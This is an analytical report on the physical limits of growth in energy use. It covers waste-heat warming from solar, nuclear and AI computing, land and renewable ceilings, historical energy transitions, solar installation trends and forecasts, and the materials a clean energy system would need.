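Solar panels add less heat than the electricity they deliver when the drop in reflectivity is smaller than the panels' efficiency. Dark sites are therefore best for the planet's heat balance, but the clear skies that suit solar farms are often over pale deserts. The table probably overstates the added heat, because clouds and air would have kept some of the light reflected by the ground from escaping to space. The reflectivity in the 30% column is also high for land, because it is the planetary average, which includes clouds.

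The nuclear case assumed 10 PW of heat in total, not 10 PW of electricity. At the Energy Institute's conventional efficiency of 33%, reactors supplying 10 PW of electricity would release 30 PW of heat and warm the planet by about 16 °C (author's calculation), well above every solar case in the table. Solar can cause about as much warming as nuclear when the nuclear figure counts primary energy, but it causes less for the same amount of electricity.

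These limits do not count against solar power today. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, recounts a calculation that the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert made in 2009 after the book *Superfreakonomics* argued that black solar panels were counterproductive. In that calculation, panels supplying all the world's electricity would cover some 53,000 square kilometres and warm the planet by about 0.006 °C, roughly 1/300 of the warming from the carbon dioxide they would displace.

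### How much power the land can supply

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives figures for the limit that land sets on solar power. A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. A good future panel might convert 25% of that to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring would reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts per square metre.

| Average power | Panel area, million km² | Share of the world's land |
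|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| 1 PW | 25 | 17% |
| 6 PW | 149 | all of it |
| 10 PW | 250 | 1.7 times all of it |

*Author's calculations at 40 watts per square metre.*

Generating 100 TW from sunlight would take an area slightly larger than Algeria, and a petawatt would take about as much land as North America. The 6 PW ceiling is generous because it assumes Antarctica and Siberia are sunny and leaves no room for crops, forests or cities. Six petawatts is about 300 times today's power use and rates 0.98 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, just short of Type I.

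Reaching 10 PW with the same panels would mean covering all the land and another 100 million square kilometres of sea. The panels at sea would add almost no heat because the water is already dark. If the land had reflected a quarter of its sunlight on average before it was covered, the whole system would add about 6 PW of heat and 3.6 °C of warming (author's calculation). The 7 °C case above would therefore need more bright ground than the Earth has.

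Covering all the land with 46% efficient panels would raise the ceiling to about 11 PW, assuming the same losses (author's calculation). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now. Starting from 20 TW, that is 60 PW, ten times the earlier land ceiling. It would require about 118 watts from every square metre of land and sea, more than half the sunlight at a sunny site (author's calculations). They offer the estimate as a rough physical limit that sets aside human constraints, and it is hard to see how people could live on Earth under those conditions.

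Balbi and Lingam's extreme case is a planet covered in perfect black panels, which would reflect nothing and collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, Kaku's figure for a Type I civilisation. Their equation gives 27 °C of warming and Budyko's slope gives 47 °C (author's calculations), although a linear estimate is unreliable that far from the present climate.

### Wind, rivers and the Earth's own heat

Other renewable flows are far smaller. Kleidon estimates the limit for wind by treating the atmosphere as a heat engine running between the tropics, which absorb 306 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the higher latitudes, which absorb 177. The more heat winds carry from the tropics to the higher latitudes, the smaller the temperature difference that drives them, so the engine's output has a maximum. Kleidon puts this at 1.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the 2.1 to 2.5 inferred from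 observations.

Turbines can capture at most about 26% of the winds' energy, or roughly 0.5 watts per square metre, because they slow the wind near the ground and the air above replaces the lost energy only at a limited rate. Single turbines and small wind farms can capture much more per square metre because they draw on energy replenished over about 100 km of surrounding air, but farms covering a continent could not. The limit is about 255 TW over the whole globe and about 75 TW over land alone (author's calculations).

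In *The Physics of Sustainability*, Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) collect figures for the other flows and estimate upper limits to the nearest power of ten.

| Source | Natural flow | Rough upper limit for human use |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 870 TW | 255 TW |
| Plant growth | 90 TW | farming and forestry already take almost 10 TW |
| Geothermal heat | 32 TW | 10 TW |
| Ocean temperature differences | not given | 10 TW |
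| Rivers | 7 TW | 1 TW |
| Tides | about 1 TW | 1 TW |

*The limit for wind is the author's conversion from Kleidon's estimate. The other figures come from Halloy and colleagues.*

Direct sunlight is the only renewable source that can supply a petawatt. Wind could in principle supply 100 TW, but only with turbines across much of the ocean. Hydropower, which is already within about a factor of ten of its limit, could not supply even today's demand.

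The geothermal figure is for heat, and converting the entire flow to electricity at the Energy Institute's conventional 10% efficiency would yield about 3 TW (author's calculation). Rock stores a great deal of heat, so people could extract it faster than the Earth replaces it, but doing so would deplete a finite store and add new heat at the surface, as using uranium does.

### From Budyko to Balbi and Lingam

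In a 1969 passage quoted by Balbi and Lingam, Budyko warned that in less than two hundred years, at the prevailing growth rate, heat from human energy use would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun. Starting from the 5 TW of the mid-1960s, that requires growth of about 5% a year. His physics has held up, but energy use has since grown by about 2.3% a year. At that rate the two would be equal about 390 years from now, centuries later than he warned (author's calculations).

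In 1975, Sebastian von Hoerner asked whether heat limits technological civilisations everywhere, since thermodynamics is the same on any planet. He used a 7% growth rate taken from the post-war boom. The astronomer Eric Chaisson returned to the question after a climate seminar in 2007. Balbi and Lingam report his estimate as about 10 °C of warming in 350 years if energy trends stay similar to today's. Their own equation gives 9 °C over the same period for 2% annual growth from 16 TW (author's calculation), which is close to Chaisson's estimate.

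*Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post on Chaisson's paper, estimates that if everyone on Earth used power at the American level, which is far above the world average, the heat would still be only about a third of a watt per square metre, comparable to natural variation in sunlight. At the present American level, ten billion people would produce about half that (author's calculation). The post attributes the problem to economies that need at least 1% growth every year and can't separate it from energy use, rather than to global prosperity at a high but steady level.

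*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the heat from AI, cites the physicist Tom Murphy's estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun by 3410. No planet could do that, so growth at that rate must stop well before then.

Balbi and Lingam estimate dates for these limits by choosing levels of warming at which habitability fails. They take the first, 6 °C, from modelling by Strona and Bradshaw (2018), who found that rapid warming of that size might collapse biodiversity worldwide as the loss of some species causes others to die out. At about 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet enters a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the oceans gradually escape to space.

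| Warming | Power needed | Years from 20 TW at 1% | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 10.4 PW | 629 | 316 | 212 |
| 12 °C | 21.5 PW | 702 | 353 | 236 |
| 42 °C | 88 PW | 843 | 424 | 284 |

*Author's calculations from Balbi and Lingam's equation, for non-solar energy.*

The paper's projection starts in 1800, when humanity used about 0.7 TW. At 1% annual growth, energy use crosses the 6 °C threshold after about 970 years (author's calculation), which is the basis for the paper's finding that a planet may lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Real growth since 1800 has been closer to 2%, so energy use is already well above that curve. The choice of threshold matters surprisingly little, since raising it from 6 °C to 42 °C delays the crossing by about 70 years at 3% growth.

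Another calculation in the paper looks wrong. Balbi and Lingam imagine a planet at the cold edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of orbits where liquid water can last, and add waste heat until it crosses the hot edge. They get a maximum Kardashev rating of 0.85 to 0.9 and a lifespan below 1,000 years at 1% growth. But those ratings correspond to 0.3 to 1 PW, which by their own equation would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 °C. Astronomers usually express the edges of the zone as multiples of the sunlight the Earth receives, and entering those multiples as if they were watts per square metre reproduces the published ratings. With the multiples converted to watts per square metre, the same method gives ratings of about 1.17 to 1.20 and lifespans of about 1,350 to 1,430 years for a Sun-like star (author's calculations). The temperature thresholds are more reliable, and by that measure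 the danger zone for Earth is at ratings of 1.0 to 1.1.

### What a global average leaves out

The heat people release is concentrated where they live. Flanner's *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009) reports a global average of 0.028 watts per square metre from non-renewable energy, but 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. The figure for the Netherlands in 2005 was 4.2, according to Flanner's slides on the study. The global average would reach that level only if people released about 2.1 PW of heat (author's calculation). In some industrial regions, direct heat already amounts to as much as 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*.

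Flanner ran a climate model to equilibrium with these regional patterns of heat. Present-day heat and a projection for 2040 produced no clear continental warming, but a scenario for 2100 produced 0.4 to 0.9 °C. Heat in that scenario averaged 0.19 watts per square metre globally, or 97 TW (author's conversion), which is close to the 100 TW level. The simple equation gives 0.06 °C for the planet as a whole. A 100 TW world that relied on fossil or nuclear energy could therefore have negligible global warming from waste heat but noticeable warming in its industrial regions.

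Balbi and Lingam check their equation against Flanner's simulations by entering 1.2 watts per square metre for the industrial regions. They get 0.36 °C of warming, against 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations. This agreement supports the equation less than they suggest, because the equation cannot represent wind carrying heat out of a region and so could give a similar answer for the wrong reasons when applied to part of the planet.

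The equation also omits the feedbacks that make climate forecasting hard. Melting ice darkens the surface and clouds may thicken or thin, but Balbi and Lingam hold albedo and the greenhouse effect constant. They expect the true warming from a given amount of heat to be larger than the equation gives. But the equation gives the equilibrium temperature, and the oceans would delay some of the warming.

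Averages miss some of the effects of solar power on a continental scale. Studies of existing solar farms have found local heating in some places and cooling in others. Panels across the tropical deserts would also increase the contrast in absorbed sunlight that drives the winds, which would change rainfall in ways that only a full climate model could estimate.

### Heat from computing

Several papers from 2026 apply the heat limit to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They put it 1,000 years away at 1% growth and 67 years away at 15%, their figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity use.

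For the second date, Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's 15% growth rate to all of humanity's energy use from the first year, even though they estimate that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's share instead puts the boiling date about 106 years away. Their equations also omit the existing greenhouse effect, so the surface starts at −18 °C. Correcting this brings the date about five years closer (author's calculations).

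*The Kelvin Limit* points out that boiling is also far too late a threshold, because the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then. Starting from AI's real share, 15% growth takes about 81 years to reach the 6 °C threshold (author's calculation). That is still within a lifetime, but it assumes that a growth rate observed over five years would continue for eight decades, multiplying AI's power use nearly 200,000 times.

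Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give a much more alarming figure of 6.5 years. They multiply the 0.3 °C they say remains before 1.5 °C of warming by the climate system's heat capacity to get 1.42 × 10²³ joules, then divide by the 2.19 × 10²² joules the Earth gains each year. Almost all of that gain comes from greenhouse gases. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts the heat people release directly at 1/36 of the annual gain. That heat alone would take about 240 years to use up the same margin, and the heat from AI's electricity more than 80,000 years, even if none of it escaped to space (author's calculations).

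Zhu and Zhu concede that AI's heat is a minor factor now, but they describe a scenario in which it shortens the countdown to four or five years. To do that, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW of extra heat, starting immediately, which is 10 to 20 times humanity's total power use (author's calculation). AI's waste heat contributes almost nothing to the global warming that the countdown describes.

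Concern about waste heat is reasonable over longer periods. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) lists the planet's capacity to shed heat among the barriers to producing knowledge with AI, and calls carbon-free power only a temporary palliative. But this barrier limits power use, and computing can grow without using more power. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and Zhu and Zhu estimate that practical chips use about 100,000 times that minimum. More efficient hardware could therefore allow much more computing before heat output had to rise.

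### Ways around the heat limit

The simplest way to avoid the heat limit is to stop increasing energy use. Balbi and Lingam note that the time left before a given level of warming is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so at 0.1% a year the 6 °C threshold is more than 6,000 years away (author's calculation). Nachtrieb and Smith list several factors that might slow AI on their own, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written training data. Halloy and colleagues want society to go further and cut its use of power and materials to a steady, lower level. Their reasons mainly concern ecosystems, metals and land. Waste heat gives little reason to cut back from 20 TW, since five times that much power would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree.

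Another option is to move the heaviest energy use off the planet, so that its waste heat radiates into space without warming the Earth. Zhu and Zhu favour this in their first paper but reject it in their second, arguing that cooling in a vacuum is difficult and launches are costly. Moving only the power stations would not solve the problem, because electricity beamed down from orbit turns into heat on the ground, as nuclear power does.

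People could also reflect sunlight to offset the heat they produce. Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space, and acknowledge unresolved engineering and political objections to both. Offsetting 1 PW would require raising the Earth's albedo from 0.300 to 0.306. Offsetting 10 PW would require raising it to 0.358, or reflecting about 8% of the sunlight the planet now absorbs (author's calculations).

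Blocking sunlight can offset at most 121 PW of human heat, which equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At that point, keeping the present temperature would require total darkness. At 2% growth, human heat would rise from 10 PW to this limit in 126 years (author's calculations). Crops and solar panels would lose light throughout this growth, so the approach suits a nuclear-powered civilisation better than a solar one.

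## How fast energy systems have grown and been replaced

World energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, and any tenfold increase in that period took at least about a century (author's calculation). Growing from 20 TW to 200 TW within a few decades would be unprecedented for the world as a whole, although some countries and some technologies have grown that fast.

### Growth since 1800

Nobody metered firewood in 1800, so the early record depends on reconstruction. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimated how much wood, straw and coal people burned, and the Energy Institute has published yearly statistics that reach back to 1965. Together they give these approximate figures:

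| Period | Power at start | Power at end | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.65 TW | 0.89 TW | 0.6% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.89 TW | 1.4 TW | 0.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.4 TW | 3.3 TW | 1.7% |
| 1950–1973 | 3.3 TW | 8.6 TW | 4.3% |
| 1973–2025 | 7.5 TW | 19.0 TW | 1.8% |

*Author's conversions and growth rates. The last row leaves out firewood and other untraded fuels, so it starts lower than the row above ends.*

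Growth in energy use sped up for a century and a half and peaked in the generation after the Second World War. Oil use grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973. Growth then slowed as oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, rich countries learned to use fuel more carefully, and their demand for heating and cars began to level off. China's industrial boom after 2000 raised the world growth rate for about a decade, but the rate has since fallen back.

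In absolute terms, growth has barely slowed. World energy use rose by an average of 0.23 TW a year between 1950 and 1973, and by 0.22 TW a year from 1973 to 2025 (author's calculations). Growth over those 75 years has therefore been closer to linear than exponential. At that pace, the world would take about 360 years to reach 100 TW, compared with 81 years if energy use grew at a steady 2% a year.

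### New sources added to old ones

Coal supplied about half the world's energy in 1900, or about 21 exajoules. Its share has since fallen, but the world burned a record 166 exajoules of coal in 2025, according to Carbon Brief, about eight times the 1900 amount. Smil estimates that people also burn roughly twice as much wood and other traditional fuel as they did in 1800. The Energy Institute reports that every major energy source reached a record in 2025, even though renewables contributed more of the growth than any other source.

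Yearly electricity output from low-emission technologies rose by 4,800 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2023, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in PV Tech's *IEA: 'Major risks' to energy security*. Total electricity consumption rose by 8,400 terawatt-hours over the same period, and coal and gas plants covered most of the difference.

Individual countries have replaced fuels outright. Britain, which ran mostly on coal for more than a century, closed its last coal power station in 2024. But worldwide, energy transitions have so far only changed each fuel's share of a growing total.

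Reaching 100 TW or more requires growth in total energy use, but most research on the speed of transitions measures shares. A new fuel can gain share quickly by taking over existing boilers, pipes and customers, whereas a larger total needs more equipment and more uses for the energy.

### Decades or years?

Smil measures a transition from the point at which a source supplies 5% of the world's energy. His approximate dates are:

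| Source | 5% of world supply | 25% | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1840 | 1875 | 50% by 1900 |
| Oil | 1915 | 1955 | about 40% in the 1970s, then a decline |
| Natural gas | 1930 | 1985 | still about a quarter |

Coal took 35 years to grow from 5% to 25% of the world's energy supply, oil took 40 and gas took 55. Arnulf Grubler, who studies technological change, estimated that the major global energy transitions took 80 to 130 years. In *The slow search for solutions* (2010), the economic historian Roger Fouquet examined several centuries of transitions in Britain, separating uses such as heating, lighting and transport. He found that innovation typically took more than 100 years and the spread that followed took nearly 50.

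Benjamin Sovacool disputed this view in *How long will it take?* (2016) with ten examples of fast energy transitions. The Netherlands discovered the Groningen gas field in 1959, and gas rose from about 5% of the country's energy in 1965 to 50% in 1971. Indonesia moved tens of millions of households from kerosene stoves to bottled gas in about three years.

France is the best-known of his examples. After the first oil shock, the government committed in 1974 to building a series of similar reactors quickly. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1973 to 65% in 1985 and 75% in 1990.

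The length of the French transition to nuclear power depends on the starting date. By 1990, it had been 16 years since the 1974 decision, 34 since France's first reactor to generate electricity started up in 1956, and 45 since the government founded its atomic energy commission in 1945. The scale of the transition also depends on the total used for comparison. The French fleet's output averaged about 36 GW in 1990, which was three-quarters of the country's electricity, about a third of its primary energy, and a fraction of a percent of the world's primary energy.

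Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied that Sovacool's cases were not comparable, because many were small, replaced one device within an existing system, or left out the earlier years of development. The three researchers prefer to measure every technology the same way, by how long it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market. Grubler's earlier work also found that countries that adopt a technology late often do so faster, because pioneers have already done the slow early work.

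Sovacool replied that past transitions are a poor guide to future ones. Most happened because a fuel was cheaper or better, and nobody tried to speed them up, whereas a government worried about climate or security can push for a faster change. The French and Dutch cases support him, since both governments planned their transitions. But each country had a technology ready to use and a population far smaller than the world's.

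Much of the disagreement between Sovacool and Fouquet comes from when they start counting. Sovacool's shorter estimate suits solar panels on Earth, because engineers have been improving them since 1954 and factories already make them by the billion. For power systems that nobody has yet built at scale, including most of those proposed for space, Fouquet's longer estimate fits better.

The United States during the Second World War is the standard example of what an economy can do in an emergency. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in early 1942 and switched to weapons, and military spending rose from under 2% of the economy to around 40%.

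The American wartime mobilisation is weaker evidence for energy growth than it first seems, because a mobilisation can change what an economy makes much faster than it can enlarge the whole economy. Factories raised wartime output largely by converting existing plants and diverting materials from consumers, and that output collapsed when the war ended. American energy use rose by only about 30% between 1940 and 1945, or 5% a year.

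### Solar power, the fastest current case

No source of comparable size is growing as fast as solar power. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), the yearly count by an international research programme on solar panels, gives the following record:

| Year | Added, GWp | Total at year's end, GWp | Approximate average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | 41 | 0.005 TW |
| 2015 | 51 | 231 | 0.03 TW |
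| 2020 | 146 | 780 | 0.10 TW |
| 2023 | 465 | 1,674 | 0.22 TW |
| 2024 | 602 | 2,276 | 0.30 TW |
| 2025 | 698 | 2,974 | 0.39 TW |

*Average output is the author's calculation, using the 2025 ratio of output to capacity throughout.*

Total solar capacity grew 72-fold in 15 years, or 33% a year, doubling about every two and a half years (author's calculation). It passed 3 TWp early in 2026, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

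Solar panels' average output is far below their rated capacity. IEA PVPS estimates that the panels in place at the end of 2025 could generate 3,378 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.39 TW. That is only about 13% of their rated capacity, because some are on shaded roofs or in cloudy countries, and IEA PVPS calls the estimate optimistic. The Energy Institute's figure of 8.7% of world electricity implies an average of about 0.32 TW during 2025, when many of the panels were not yet running. On either figure, solar supplies less than 2% of the world's 20 TW, though a larger share of the energy that does useful work.

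Yearly solar additions are now large by historical standards. The panels installed in 2025 should generate about 90 GW on average, two and a half times the output of the French nuclear fleet in 1990 (author's calculation). Solar met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

Estimates of the solar capacity installed in 2025 differ by about 10%. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* reports Ember's count of 647 GW, while the trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, gives almost 700 GW. IEA PVPS could confirm only 608 GW from official and industry data and added 90 GW from expert estimates. Most of the gap comes from China, where official figures for large plants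 often give the maximum power they can send to the grid, while IEA PVPS counts the rated capacity of their panels, which is higher.

### The slowdown of 2026

The IEA expects yearly solar installations to fall 14% in 2026, from the 634 GW it counted in 2025 to 547 GW, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). This would be the first drop in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August, and its latest cut was its third of the year, according to *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026).

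Most of the fall is in China, where BloombergNEF expects developers to install 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025. Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments for their electricity but now must sell it at market prices, which are far lower. Several other large markets have more midday solar power than they can use, so grid operators order some plants to switch off, a practice known as curtailment.

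The official capacity of China's fleet reached 1.33 TW at the end of October 2026, up 16.3% in a year, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

The world has more than enough factory capacity for the solar modules it installs. IEA PVPS says that keeping existing factories busy would take about 1 TWp of installations a year, and the world is installing little more than half of that. Module prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, and manufacturers' combined losses since early 2024 have approached 5 billion dollars. IEA PVPS now sees permits, grid connections and curtailment risk as the growing obstacles to installation.

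Both forecasters expect growth to resume slowly in 2027. The IEA expects installations of 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, roughly what the world installed in 2025. If installations stayed at 650 GWp a year and panels lasted 30 years, the fleet would stop growing at about 20 TWp, because every new panel would replace an old one. That fleet would produce 2.5 to 4 TW on average. Maintaining an average output of 100 TW would take 17 to 20 TWp of new panels every year, about 25 to 30 times 2025 installations (author's calculations).

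### S-curves

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of customers. Forecasters describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

C(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

C is the amount installed in year t, L is the ceiling it approaches, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the year C reaches half of L. On this curve the growth rate is k(1 − C/L), which falls in a straight line to zero as capacity approaches the ceiling. A forecaster can therefore estimate L by plotting past growth rates against capacity and extending the line to zero.

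The estimated ceiling is very unstable while a technology is growing quickly. World solar capacity grew by 22% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2023. Growth was speeding up, so those years imply no ceiling. Growth of 39%, 36% and 31% in 2023, 2024 and 2025 implies a ceiling of about 7.6 TWp, or 1 TW of average output. Adding a 14% fall in installations for 2026 lowers the ceiling to about 5.8 TWp (author's calculations).

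Neither figure is very reliable. The IEA expects another 3.6 TW of solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would take installed capacity past the lower ceiling within five years, in a period the forecasters consider slow.

Aleh Cherp and colleagues used S-curves more cautiously in a 2021 study of wind and solar power in individual countries. They estimated the fastest growth, at the middle of the curve, rather than the ceiling, because the fastest growth is easier to identify once growth has stopped speeding up. At its peak, solar typically grew each year by about 0.6% of a country's electricity supply. In 2025 it grew by about 2% of the whole world's supply (author's calculation from the Energy Institute's figures), so the early adopters' growth rates were a poor predictor of how fast solar could grow with cheap panels.

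Nuclear power is the main reason not to assume that fast growth will last. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of reactors by 2000, but the world had built only about a tenth of that. Nuclear's share of world electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen by about half.

### Learning curves

Learning curves forecast cost. The usual form, known as Wright's law, is:

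cost = c₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

X is everything produced so far, and c₀ is the cost when that total was X₀. Each doubling of X lowers the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). Solar modules have had a learning rate of roughly 20% over several decades. Building the 550 TWp needed for about 100 TW of average power would take 7.5 more doublings of X. At that learning rate, modules would then be about 80% cheaper than today (author's calculation).

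Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer applied this method to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They tested it on past data for more than 50 technologies and used the forecasting errors to estimate a range of likely costs. The older models they reviewed had expected the cost of solar to fall by an average of 2.6% a year in the 2010s, but it fell by about 15% a year. In their own fast scenario, solar, wind and batteries kept up their recent growth for about another decade and largely replaced fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimated that this would save about 12 trillion dollars compared with keeping the existing system.

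Solar growth kept up with that scenario from 2020 to 2025, averaging 31% a year. Continuing at that rate in 2026 would require about 910 GWp of new panels (author's calculation), far more than the roughly 550 GWp forecasters now expect.

Prices fell faster than the learning curve implies. Cumulative capacity doubled about 1.3 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, which at a 20% learning rate should have lowered prices by about a quarter (author's calculation). Prices in China fell by more than 60%, so the drop reflects overcapacity and manufacturers selling at a loss as well as better production, and some of it could reverse.

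S-curves and learning curves can lead to opposite conclusions from the same solar data. In an S-curve, slower growth is evidence of a low ceiling. A learning curve has no ceiling and no dates, so slower growth only delays the next fall in cost. It also requires an assumption about how much people will build, which is what a long-run growth forecast is trying to establish. Way and colleagues showed that a fast transition would be cheap, but they assumed its growth path. Lower prices do increase panel sales, but a panel that produces only at midday, when the grid already has too much power, may not be worth buying at any price.

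### How official forecasts erred

For most of solar's history, official forecasts of its growth were too low. *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) describes a new book about the International Energy Agency's consistent underestimates. The agency's scenarios often showed yearly installations levelling off just as actual installations were accelerating, partly because the scenarios included little government action beyond existing policies.

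The IEA's forecasts for renewables in general were also too low. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* found that the agency's 2022 outlook for growth was 76% higher than its 2020 outlook. Even the 2022 outlook was too low. The agency expected 2,400 GW of new renewable capacity over five years, according to DW's *IEA predicts renewable energy to overtake coal by 2025*, but the world built about 1,490 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone (author's calculation from IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026)).

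More recently, forecasters have also overestimated solar growth. In early 2025 BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of new solar in 2026, 35% more than it expects now, pv magazine reports. By December it was forecasting the first decline in installations in its records and said the industry was "entering a low-growth phase", according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). SolarPower Europe has cut its forecast for total capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 TW, PV Tech reports.

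The IEA forecasts flat installations to 2030. Its earlier forecasts of flat installations were wrong for years, which is a reason for some scepticism. This time, though, installations are already falling, and another forecaster that had recently been too optimistic gives almost the same figures.

Some researchers still expect far more solar power by mid-century. Alberi, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Historical and future learning for the new era of multi-terawatt photovoltaics*, say that many scenarios have more than 75 TW of solar capacity by 2050, which would produce an average of roughly 10 to 15 TW. They also project that factories could make about 3 TW of panels a year by 2050, according to pv magazine's *Solar module efficiency could exceed 35% by 2050*. Growing from today's 3 TWp to 75 TWp by 2050 would take an average of 3 TWp of new panels a year, not counting replacements (author's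 calculation), so both projections can be right only if factories expand early.

### What a tenfold rise would require

Raising world energy use from 20 to 200 TW in 30 years would require growth of 8% a year. The fastest sustained global growth on record is 4.3% a year over 23 years, which multiplied energy use by 2.6. Even reaching 100 TW in 30 years would require 5.5% a year (author's calculations).

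China's energy use rose by about 8% a year from 2000 to 2013, and South Korea's rose roughly tenfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. But both countries could buy from and sell to the rest of the world. South Korea imported nearly all its oil, along with foreign technology, and sold much of its factories' output abroad. If the whole world's energy use grew that fast, the world would have to make all the equipment itself and buy everything it produced.

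The source that supplied the growth would have to expand much faster than the total. If solar provided nearly all of the 200 TW, its output would have to rise about 500-fold, or 23% a year for 30 years. Oil output grew perhaps fortyfold over the 60 years in which its share of world supply rose from 5% to 40%. Solar has grown faster than 23% a year since 2010, but from a very small base. In the final year of a 30-year rise to 200 TW, the world would have to add about 15 TW, which would take 75 to 90 TWp of panels, more than a hundred times what it installed in 2025 (author's calculations).

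Mines, factories, grids and demand would also have to grow. Past growth depended on new uses for energy, such as railways, cars and electric appliances, that spread over decades. According to the Energy Institute, electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, partly because of newer uses such as electric vehicles and data centres. In wartime America, demand did not limit aircraft production because the government bought everything the factories could make. Solar manufacturers in 2026 have no such buyer, and nearly half of their capacity is idle.

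## Materials for a clean energy system by mid-century

Researchers have studied the materials needed to replace fossil fuels by about 2050 in far more detail than those for any larger energy system. By the estimates below, the world would then run on about 7 to 11 TW of electricity (author's conversion). Most studies find that there is enough ore but expect that some metals, especially copper, will be hard to produce fast enough. Michaux (2024), in *Estimation of the quantity of metals to phase out fossil fuels*, concluded that known reserves fall far short, mainly because he assumed that batteries would store weeks of electricity.

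### How a material inventory works

A material inventory multiplies the equipment built each year by the material in each unit, then subtracts what recyclers recover:

newly mined material = (capacity added + capacity replaced) × material intensity − material recovered

Material intensity is the mass of a material per unit of generating capacity. Analysts multiply it by the capacity to be built each year to estimate annual demand, which they compare with current mine output. They compare total demand over several decades with reserves. If annual demand exceeds mine output, companies need more mines and refineries. If total demand exceeds reserves, they must also find new deposits, make lower-grade ore profitable to mine or use less of the material.

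The table shows a copper calculation for solar power in 2048. It assumes that companies build 3 TWp that year, the average pace needed to reach 75 TWp by 2050, and that recyclers recover 80% of the copper from panels installed in 2023. The copper intensity comes from Tesla's *Master Plan Part 3* (2023), a proposal for a world without fossil fuels.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New solar capacity | 3,000 GWp |
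| Copper per GWp | 4,300 tonnes |
| Copper in the new systems | 12.9 million tonnes |
| Copper recovered from 465 GWp of old systems | 1.6 million tonnes |
| Newly mined copper | 11.3 million tonnes |
| Share of current mine output (23 million tonnes a year) | 49% |
| Twenty-five such years, as a share of reserves (880 million tonnes) | 32% |

*Author's calculations. The reserve figure is the US Geological Survey's for 2022.*

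Building solar power alone would use half of today's annual copper output, but 25 years at that rate would use only a third of reserves. Recycling would make little difference because the panels available to recycle would date from around 2023, when the world installed far fewer than it would be building in 2048.

### What solar panels would need

*Primary and Secondary Material Flows for the Future Global Deployment* (Abdelbaky, Xu and colleagues, 2026), produced for IEA PVPS, gives a much fuller inventory. It models silicon panels, which make up about 98% of production, and assumes that capacity grows from today's 3 TWp to between 29 and 75 TWp by 2050. Even the low case requires an average of about 1 TWp of new panels a year, 1.5 times what the world installed in 2025 (author's calculation).

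The model tracks nine elements as manufacturers move between cell designs and use less material per watt. A more efficient panel needs less glass, frame and mounting for each watt. An earlier model of this kind, described in pv magazine's *Scientists estimate material demand for all silicon PV module technologies by 2050* (2024), capped efficiency at 26% for the better ordinary silicon cells and 39% for cells with a second light-absorbing layer.

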